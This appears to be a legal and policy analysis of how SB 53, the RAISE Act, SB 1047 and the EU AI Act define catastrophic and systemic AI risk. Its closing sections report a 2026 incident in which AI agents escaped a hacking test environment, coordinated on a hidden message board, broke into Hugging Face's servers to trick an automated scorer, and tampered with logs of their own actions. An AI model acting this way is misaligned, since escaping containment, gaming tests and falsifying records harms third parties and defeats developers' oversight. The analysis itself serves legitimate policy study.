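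The changes to the cyber clause probably matter more than the changes to the figures. SB 1047's clause covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, so it would have left out an attack on a chain of casinos. SB 53 has no such limit. But the final law excludes any attack that people meaningfully supervise, while SB 1047 and the July draft both covered some help that a model gave to human hackers. A gang that used a model to write its malware and did the rest itself could cause $5 billion in damage without meeting the final definition.

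The shorter list of crimes also excludes some accidents. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence. If a model ran a chemical plant so carelessly that an explosion killed 80 people, prosecutors could have compared its conduct with a grossly negligent manager's. Under SB 53, they would have to show that the conduct would have been murder or assault if a human had done it, or that the model had evaded someone's control, which is the only kind of incident the later texts add.

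### Four invented cases

In the first case, a poisoner uses a frontier model's expert-level help to make a toxin and kills 40 people. The weapon is on the list and the deaths arise from a single incident, but 40 casualties are too few to meet the definition. If the attack also seriously injured 11 others, the total of 51 would be enough. Because the definition concerns risk, a company assessing the model beforehand would have to consider how many people such an attack could harm. A toxin that killed 40 people in a half-empty station could have killed 200 at rush hour, so the model may have posed a catastrophic risk even though the actual attack fell below the casualty threshold.

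Now suppose a model with no human supervision impersonates company executives over a year and tricks a thousand firms into sending it $1.1 million each. The total is $1.1 billion, and theft by false pretense is a listed crime. But the damage must come from a "single incident", and these deceptions are most naturally a thousand incidents, each far below $1 billion. The July draft would have covered them as one scheme. If the model had sent every message in one night, a prosecutor might still argue that the frauds formed a single incident, and the law doesn't settle the point. If each firm had lost exactly $1 million, the total would also be too low, because the damage must be more than $1 billion.

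In the third case, a company estimates that its model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of helping someone cause an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. That is 200 times the number of deaths in the law's definition, and the company has foreseen the danger, so the case depends on whether the risk is "material". The expected toll is one death a year. A model certain to contribute to an attack that kills 40 people every year would have an expected toll 40 times higher, but no single attack would reach the law's casualty figure. The better reading is that the epidemic risk is material, because a law about catastrophes would achieve little if companies could disregard every unlikely one, but the text doesn't prevent a company from concluding the opposite.

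In the last case, a model acting alone shuts down the computers of 30 hospitals in one network for two weeks. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances have to drive farther. Statisticians later estimate 60 extra deaths, but no doctor can identify a patient who would otherwise have lived. The hospitals spend $200 million to restore data and equipment and lose $1.4 billion in revenue. Whether the incident meets the definition depends on how much of this harm can be proved and counted. If a court rejected the statistical estimate and didn't treat lost revenue as lost property, only the $200 million would count. The company's earlier assessment would have needed only a forecast that such a shutdown could kill more than 50 people, not proof about individual patients.

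### The arguments over numerical thresholds

Supporters of numerical thresholds can argue that they help companies understand what the law is about. A safety team can plan tests for whether its model could contribute to an attack with more than 50 victims. If the law said only "serious", the team would first have to guess what officials meant. But a figure makes only one element of a law precise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Hochul's complaint that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", even though that act already counted deaths and dollars. California's version still leaves companies to interpret "material", "serious injury" and "incident".

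Figures also limit officials' discretion. *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines Governor Newsom demanding that the attorney general shut down the chatbot Grok over posts on X. The attorney general replies that the bill deals only with catastrophic harm, and would struggle to convince a court that the posts had caused $500 million in damage. A definition without figures gives officials more discretion. A pending New York bill, described in the New York State Assembly's *A10210 Summary*, would create a crime of corporate catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as "widespread injury or damage" by fire, flood, poison gas or any other means, so prosecutors would decide how widespread the injury or damage must be.

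A dollar threshold limits an enforcer's discretion only as far as the rest of the definition allows. SB 1047 had a catch-all for comparable harms and no number for "mass casualties", so a determined attorney general could have avoided the $500 million figure altogether. The argument that thresholds limit discretion is much stronger for SB 53, which has a closed list of harms and a number for each kind.

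Critics can reply that the figures are arbitrary. Between August 2024 and September 2025, the dollar threshold in these bills doubled, and the casualty threshold went from unspecified to 100 and then to 50. The final figures equate 50 casualties with $1 billion, or $20 million per person, while the original RAISE Act's figures came to $10 million per person. The definitions contain no justification for weighing a casualty twice as heavily in the later version, or for weighing a serious injury as heavily as a death.

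The same is true of most legal limits, including speed limits, and a company can comply with an arbitrary limit as long as it knows the number. The exact number also matters less in a forecast than after a real event, when officials can count the victims. Nobody can predict whether a future chemical attack would injure 60 people or 90, so a model that could help with such an attack will usually raise concern whichever threshold the law uses.

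A more serious objection is that the definition has no number for probability, so a company could dismiss a disaster like the epidemic as too unlikely. The usual defense is that no one could check a more precise rule. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect that insurers will have too few incidents to build actuarial models of catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted chemical or biological attacks. They add that even good records may not predict future attacks well, because attackers change their methods. They think California was wise to focus on reporting, because reports could provide some of the missing data.

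That is a good argument against putting a fixed probability in the statute today, but it doesn't explain why the law lets companies keep their own cutoffs secret. A legislature could require each company to publish the probability at which it treats a risk as material, so that outsiders could at least compare companies.

The definition also excludes harm that accumulates across incidents, so it covers a billion-dollar cyberattack but not the thousand frauds that together cost as much. In the law's defense, police, courts and legislators can see frequent small losses and respond as they mount up, while a single disaster may give no warning. Theft is also already a crime. Still, California could have kept five words from the July draft and covered linked frauds without lowering the $1 billion figure. The most likely explanation for their removal is political, since the bill's supporters were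 narrowing it to reduce opposition.

Other critics object that the definitions omit harms that are neither physical nor financial, such as discrimination and surveillance. The Center for Data Innovation replies that these belong in separate laws about how people use AI systems, and cites Colorado's law on automated decisions and Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act. Frontier laws instead concern how companies build a few very capable models. This division is reasonable because a small, cheap model can discriminate in hiring as readily as a frontier model can.

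The reply doesn't help with large economic harms. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* counts "an AI-triggered financial meltdown" among the catastrophic risks of AI, but under SB 53 the fall in share prices would not count toward the $1 billion. This exclusion is practical, because otherwise a minor cyberattack on a company worth $500 billion would cross the threshold as soon as its shares fell by a little over 0.2 percent. But it also means the law treats a panic that wipes out pension savings the same as a bad day on the stock market.

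The hospital case also shows that definitions based on deaths and dollars can miss serious harm to a society from the loss of a service, when nobody can prove a death or price the damage. By contrast, the EU's approach also includes infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks.

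## "Systemic risk": the European Union's definition and how models are classified

The EU AI Act calls the most serious dangers of AI models "systemic risk". The term includes harm to rights and to society, but it covers only dangers that come with abilities like those of the best models at the time. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths, a sum of money or a list of incidents. Companies could hardly apply such a loose standard by themselves, so the Act adds a compute threshold and a procedure for disputing a model's classification.

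### The definition, part by part

Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines "systemic risk". The risk must first be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This excludes dangers that weak models pose just as much, such as spam, since a small free model can write a million junk emails. Help with designing a pathogen meets this condition if only the strongest models can give it.

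The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", but the Act doesn't quantify "significant". The law also deals with weapons and rights, but this phrase refers to the market probably because the EU passed the Act mainly under its treaty power to regulate the internal market. President Biden similarly had to connect his order to national defense.

This impact can result from the models' "reach", or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The first three resemble the interests in Executive Order 14110. Fundamental rights, which include privacy and freedom from discrimination, have no counterpart in the American definitions. For example, a model that could identify anonymous critics of a government from their writing style might do great harm to rights without injuring anyone or damaging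 property. "Society as a whole" is even vaguer, and could cover a loss of public trust in elections.

Finally, the harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them. If a model miscalculates drug doses and 400 software makers build on it, the same mistake can reach thousands of clinics. The phrase fits an attack by a lone terrorist less well, because that harm starts with one user, but it is better read as including the spread of the dangerous ability itself through a widely available model. Otherwise the definition would exclude chemical and biological weapons, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as its first example of systemic risk.

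### High-impact capabilities and the moving frontier

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative, so a model that hasn't changed can stop meeting it when its competitors improve.

Legislators had reason to concentrate on the newest models, because nobody knows what those models can do until people have used them for a while. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would also have gone out of date quickly. But a model doesn't become less dangerous just because a better one exists. If it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent in 2026, it can still do so in 2029, when it may be far behind the frontier. Defenses may have improved by then, or free models may offer the same help, in which case restricting this one would achieve little. Neither is certain,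 and the definition doesn't account for either.

The wording also leaves open how many models are among "the most advanced", and whether a model has to match them in everything or only in one dangerous skill. The word "recorded" may exclude abilities that a company has seen in an unreleased model and told nobody about, in which case the official frontier would lag behind the most advanced models that exist.

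Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market "due to its reach", according to the copy in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*. On that view, a mediocre model with a huge number of users could qualify. But Article 3(65) ties every systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The article should prevail if the two conflict, because a recital can help to interpret a rule but can't replace it. The Commission's research arm published six studies on general-purpose models in October 2025, and MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists reach and compute thresholds among their subjects.

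### The four named risks in the Code of Practice

A company that took Article 3(65) literally would have to consider almost everything that could go wrong in a society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply, narrows the task. It names four systemic risks that every signatory with a covered model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps someone carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials;
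- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- cyber offence: the model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible;
- harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behavior of large groups or of important decision-makers.

The first three closely match the examples in Executive Order 14110. The EU added manipulation, which would be hard to fit into SB 53 because a campaign of false stories could swing an election without killing anyone or destroying property.

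These four risks are a minimum. Under the Code, a signatory must also list other risks its model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and decide which of them are systemic. The signatory considers the source of each risk and the nature of the harm, including how fast it would spread and how hard it would be to reverse.

Suppose 300 banks use one model to screen loan applications, and it gives lower scores to people with foreign names. The harm affects a fundamental right and spreads along the value chain. But a much weaker model could be just as biased, so the developer could conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it out. Officials might disagree, since the Commission's 2024 explanation mentions "harmful discrimination" at scale as a possible systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing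 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also mentions threats to fundamental rights alongside the four named risks. But the developer makes the first decision and has little reason to add to its own work.

### From presumption to designation

The EU's rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose, which is that its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The small virus model discussed earlier works only with genetic sequences, so it would fail the second condition and would probably fall outside the systemic-risk rules, however dangerous it was.

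A general-purpose model can enter the stricter category in two ways under the European Commission's *Article 51*. It may have high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such a model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, counted under the Commission's guidelines. This presumption stands until someone disproves it, so the compute figure is less decisive in the EU than in the US state laws, where it is part of the definition of a frontier model.

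The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market, to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

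According to the FAQ, a provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Article 52 doesn't specify whether a model's "specific characteristics" include safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The FAQ's emphasis on capabilities suggests that the provider of a very capable model with strong safeguards would have a weak case, as it would have had under Executive Order 14110.

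Filing the arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that stopped complying while it waited would be taking a considerable risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. In either case it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The first four listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. The rest cover tested capabilities, including autonomy and access to tools, and the model's business customers and other users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high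 impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The annex doesn't weight the criteria. The Commission could designate a model mainly for its test results, or perhaps mainly for its popularity, so a company can't calculate the outcome in advance. From six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", and it can ask again six months after each refusal. Article 52 gives no equivalent right to a company whose model is in the category because of its training compute, although that model may fall behind the frontier just as quickly.

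### Two invented models

Suppose a company in Tallinn plans to train a model called Linden with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, mostly on official documents in the EU's 24 languages. The company will use old training methods and repetitive data, and expects Linden to perform about as well as the leading models did three years earlier. It has 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so training will take about 35 days.

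The company knows on the first day that it will exceed 10^25, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks, before Linden is half trained. Its arguments are due with the notification, but it can't yet test the finished model. At best, it can offer a forecast based on smaller models trained the same way.

If the forecast is sound, the company should win. A model three years behind the frontier doesn't match the most advanced models, so it has no high-impact capabilities, and under Article 3(65) any risk it poses can't be systemic. The word "exceptionally" is an obstacle because it implies that few models above the threshold should avoid classification. That was more reasonable when few developers could afford so much computation. If the threshold stays at 10^25 while the frontier advances, more models like Linden will cross it and the exception will become routine. The Act requires the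 Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and *Recital 111* calls it an "initial" one.

Winning might not settle the matter either. If 12,000 European businesses register to use Linden, the annex presumes that it has a high impact on the market, and the Commission could consider designating it for its reach. That would test whether a model can be designated for its popularity even if it lacks advanced abilities.

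The second model, Kestrel, took only 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its developer used very good data and long post-training on software. Kestrel is as good as any model at finding and exploiting flaws in computer networks, but ordinary at law, medicine and translation.

No presumption applies to Kestrel, but its developer may still have to notify the Commission. Article 52 requires notification when a model has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and compute is only one way of showing them. The Commission's own summary of Article 52 supports this reading, since it says providers must notify when a model meets "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities". The FAQ mentions only the compute threshold when it explains the duty, so the developer has some excuse for not notifying. The developer could also argue that Kestrel matches the best models in one skill but not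 in general.

That second argument is weak. Cyber offence is one of the four named risks, and a model doesn't need to translate well to help an attacker break into a power company. If the Commission learned of Kestrel's abilities, it could designate the model. Kestrel's parameter count and training compute would weigh against designation, while its test results, autonomy and access to tools would weigh in favor. If the Commission designated Kestrel on March 1, 2027, the developer could ask for a reassessment starting September 1. By then newer models might have made Kestrel's hacking unremarkable, which would arguably be a new reason to remove the designation.

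This route is weak because it depends on someone noticing Kestrel first. Training compute leaves traces such as chip purchases and electricity bills, but an ability may be visible only to people who test for it. Still, the EU can cover Kestrel, while the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would cover neither model because training each used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Comparison with the American terms

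The European definition includes several of the harms that "catastrophic risk" excludes. It doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so it could cover a model that defrauds a thousand companies over a year. It could also cover the two-week shutdown of 30 hospitals, even if nobody could prove a death, because the disruption would harm public health. An AI-triggered financial crash might also qualify.

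The EU's approach leaves the required severity uncertain. A European safety team has no figures for deaths or dollars like California's and has to decide what is "significant", which is not much clearer than "serious" was in the 2023 executive order. The Code of Practice helps identify the kinds of harm that count but sets no common threshold for how much harm is enough. Critics of American definitions that count deaths and dollars should find the EU's approach more complete, but they would have trouble explaining where its limits are.

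The vagueness of the EU's definition is less of a problem than it might be, because a company can learn whether the stricter rules apply without resolving it. The rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission agrees otherwise. Under the state laws, the developer of a harmless translation model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has no comparable way to argue for an exemption. The EU's procedure is fairer to such a developer, but it takes time and expertise on both sides, and a regulator judging forecasts and benchmark scores can make mistakes that a simple count would avoid.

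### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. The omnibus didn't change the classification procedure. New and amended passages are labeled in the Commission's text of July 27, 2026, and Articles 51 and 52 have no such labels. The omnibus mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category that depends on how people use AI, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

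The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the Commission, describes informal talks with companies as the "first tool of choice" and says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

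According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wouldn't name the recipients. In an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release.

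Outsiders know much less about the classifications themselves. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's page on that article links to its guidelines but not to a list, and its FAQ on the procedure doesn't name any model that the Commission has designated or exempted. Without examples, a company like Linden's has no precedent to follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter that makes a related complaint. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

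The first serious dispute concerns models that are still being tested. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and broke into other organizations' systems. On September 11, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission asked both companies for details. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

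Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these events, because it exempts research and both companies were running tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's FAQ supports that view, since it says providers must assess systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. If the exemption covered every internal test, the duty to assess risks from development would apply to very little.

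## The Hugging Face incident: a serious event that fell below the legal line

The best documented of these escapes happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of AI agents left the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. An agent is software that uses an AI model and tools to carry out a task with little human direction. Of the three states' frontier laws, only California's was in force at the time, and the state's emergency office said the event did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report.

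### What happened

According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were working on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. It relied on an isolated environment with no direct internet access to contain the agents, but they found a way out.

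Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The disclosure reported unauthorized access to some internal data sets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. Hugging Face said five customer data sets were involved, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

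OpenAI accepted responsibility on July 21. In its July post, it said its own security team discovered the activity, while California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. The timeline in OpenAI's August report, as described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), partly supports both accounts. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. An internal alert followed on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own.

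At OpenAI's request, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior and published their findings on August 26. About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary by Redwood's Greenblatt (2026). They exchanged about 70,000 messages. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack lasted six days, while the state's figure is about two and a half. The figures probably differ because the attack began on July 8 but peaked between July 11 and July 13.

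OpenAI first thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. They also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

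The California, New York and Illinois laws all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", and all three define it identically. The definition has four categories:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
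- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that every category of reportable incident under SB 53 except deception requires actual harm. The incident caused no known injury, so the categories for theft of weights and loss of control do not apply. OpenAI plainly did lose control of its agents, but a loss of control that hurts nobody is not reportable on that ground alone.

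The incident falls outside the catastrophic-risk category because it caused too little harm. The attack was a kind that SB 53 lists, since the agents carried it out without meaningful human supervision and had evaded their developer's control. But the harm amounted to a few copied data sets and the cost of rebuilding some servers, far below the $1 billion threshold.

### The case for deception

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by cheating on its test, or might have used every available means to finish a task. The August findings make deception much easier to argue, because an agent that alters a record of its own actions is trying to mislead whoever or whatever reads it.

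It is less clear that the agents deceived "the frontier developer". They were trying to fool a scoring program into giving them a better grade. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this is not an attack on the company's monitoring. The state could reply that OpenAI ran the scorer to find out what its models could do, and that a false log misleads any employee who later reads it.

The deception must also have served to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents got past OpenAI's main control, the isolated environment, by exploiting a software flaw, which is more like breaking in than deceiving someone. The clearest deception came in the dispute with the scorer. Unless the scorer or the logs count as monitoring, the agents subverted controls and deceived a program, but did not use the deception to subvert the controls.

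Sources disagree about whether the exception for evaluations covers the test OpenAI was running. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it as covering that kind of test. Arnold and Llerena note that the test was meant to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the exception applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. If the exception covered every evaluation, those words would have no purpose.

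Arnold and Llerena consider the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest to meet. They argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that an attack that does limited damage falls far short of one that kills 50 people. The opposite view is also reasonable. OpenAI itself called the event "unprecedented" and said it implied that hacking abilities seen in tests also work against real systems. An agent that can break into a well-run technology company might also break into a hospital. But the law requires the incident to demonstrate the increase in risk, and it doesn't specify a baseline for measuring that increase.

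On the July facts, OpenAI had a good argument that it didn't have to report. After August its argument was weaker, though a court could still accept it.

### Which threshold the state meant

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs 16 days later, and the office apparently did not change its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require a report every time an AI company is involved in a cyber incident.

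"Threshold" could refer to the four incident categories or to the compute threshold of 10^26 operations that defines a frontier model. If the categories excluded the event, a similar attack that injured someone would be reportable. If the models were below the compute threshold, SB 53 would not require a report even if the attack had killed people, because every category requires a frontier model to be involved.

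Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, added to the confusion by saying it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. The remark seems to be about compute, but it referred to September 2025, and a company could have trained a much larger model by the following July. OpenAI's July disclosure doesn't give the training compute of either model.

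The official record doesn't establish why the event fell below the legal line. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the emergency office's reporting page, covers what developers should submit but not this event. The spokesperson's statement is about kinds of incident, so the categories are the more likely explanation. The event may also have failed on both grounds.

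### Designed for catastrophes, or too late to warn of them

The outcome is defensible. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, and this was a data breach that the victim detected and contained. Hugging Face told the police and the public within days, and OpenAI followed. If companies had to report every escape from a test environment, a small state office might miss a serious one. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law is still strong, and Governor Newsom's office said its design allows for updates as threats change.

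Legislators wanted incident reports so that they could learn about dangers early. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reports should produce the information needed to judge a risk, but under the present rule a company has no duty to report until it has that information. OpenAI would have had to work out whether its agents had "deceived" it and whether catastrophe had become more likely, and it had a strong incentive to answer no.

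Events since July support the critics. According to the state's allegations, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. Voluntary disclosure worked for the Hugging Face attack partly because the victim had already published its own account. If an escape has no outside victim, or the victim never notices, the developer may be the only one able to report it.

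METR and Redwood's investigation was also voluntary, and OpenAI set its scope. Mission Local reported that the investigators agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. They could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's managers had known since the first signs of trouble in May.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security. The July attack fits all three descriptions. Reporting need not take much work, since the existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Writing eighty summaries would be a modest burden for a company of OpenAI's size, and the emergency office could request more detail about the few events that looked serious.

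### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Wiener also told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. The bill's reporting requirement supports him. Developers would have had to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident", which could be a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. The incident did not have to involve deception or injury. The agents acted without a user's request, and the test environment's technical controls failed critically.

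But SB 1047 also required the incident to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53. The bill applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, so if the prototype had been too small for SB 53, it would have been too small for SB 1047 as well. Wiener is probably right if the models were large enough, though "covered" is a stronger word than the text justifies.

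Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, makes a different argument for the bill, which is that the yearly outside audits and further precautions it required might have prevented the escape. That is plausible, but auditors would have had to find a flaw that OpenAI's own engineers had missed.

### OpenAI's proposed amendments

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, asked California on August 21 to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

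The Hugging Face attack easily fits this definition, and nobody would have to prove deception or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But the words "third party" exclude a lot. In July, OpenAI also disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The definition wouldn't cover that incident if the model didn't break through anyone else's security. It also wouldn't cover an agent that took over OpenAI's own network and went no further, although that may be the better early warning.

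Some observers suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra staff and monitoring could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California could address the concern about competition by limiting the new duties to large developers, as SB 53 already does with its requirement to publish a safety framework. OpenAI's request came in the last days of the legislative session, which left little time to act on it.

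### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under much older and more general laws. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance provisions, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight while ignoring signs that agents were escaping. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, and the argument here is that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. Neither claim requires 50 casualties, $1 billion in damage or a model trained with 10^26 operations.

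The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Those orders would probably matter more than the penalties the state also seeks, which are $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 escapes as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer the company misled.

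OpenAI disputes the state's account. A spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs' escapes may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they don't excuse it if it misled its customers.

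The lawsuit shows that California can act against a developer without a critical safety incident, but a lawsuit is a slow substitute for a reporting rule. Bonta's office first had to learn of the problem, open an investigation and issue a subpoena, and it says OpenAI still withheld details of most incidents.

### The 2023 order and the EU definition

The attack would have been strong evidence of a serious risk to security under Executive Order 14110, had President Trump not rescinded it. The order's test was based on a model's capabilities, so the small amount of damage would not have mattered. The agents found and exploited unknown flaws in the systems of two companies, which closely matches the order's example of powerful offensive cyber operations, although it is debatable whether these systems count as a "wide range" of targets. The altered logs are also evidence of evading oversight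 through deception. OpenAI could not have relied on the filters in its public products, because the order's test applied regardless of safeguards.

But the order used "serious risk" to classify models, and did not separately require companies to report incidents. If the prototype was above the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had to give the government its red-teaming results. Officials might therefore have learned in June that the prototype was very good at hacking, but not been told in July that it had escaped.

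The incident also fits the EU's definition of systemic risk. Cyber offence and loss of control are both named risks in the Code of Practice, and the abilities involved were close to the frontier. The definition also requires that harm can spread along the value chain, which is easy to show here. Thousands of developers build on models they download from Hugging Face, so an agent that had corrupted a popular model could have harmed the customers of every developer who used it. Hugging Face found no tampering, but the EU definition includes reasonably foreseeable harm.

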